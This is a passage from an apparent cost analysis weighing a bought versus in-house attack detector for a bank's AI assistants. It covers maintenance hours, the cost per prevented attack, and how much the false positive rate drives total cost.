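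A break-in at the vendor could cancel out more than half of the hours the bank saves in a month. If the bank had to replace 100 credentials after an incident like LiteLLM's, at half an hour each, it would spend 50 hours.

If a bank with ten similar assistants used one in-house detector for all of them, the detector's 80 hours of maintenance would come to 8 hours per assistant. The in-house option would then cost £14,335 per assistant, £3,260 less than the bought stack, unless the vendor offered a discount. Buying therefore makes most sense for a company with one or two applications that needs a detector but has nobody to maintain it.

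Compared with having no detector, the stack adds 32 hours and £12,515 a month. If it prevents 60 successful attacks, each costs £209 to stop, more than four times the bank's £50 refund limit. If the limits on data and tools already stop 54 of those attacks, the stack prevents only the other six, at about £2,086 each. That could be worthwhile if one of the six would have revealed a woman's balance to her abusive former husband, but it would be a poor way to prevent false refunds.

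The false positive rate affects these costs more than the testing fee does. If the detector's false positive rate fell from 1 to 0.1 per cent and it still caught the same attacks, the bank would save about £5,400 a month in phone calls and staff time. The bank could therefore pay the vendor £4,000 more each month for that detector and still save about £1,400.
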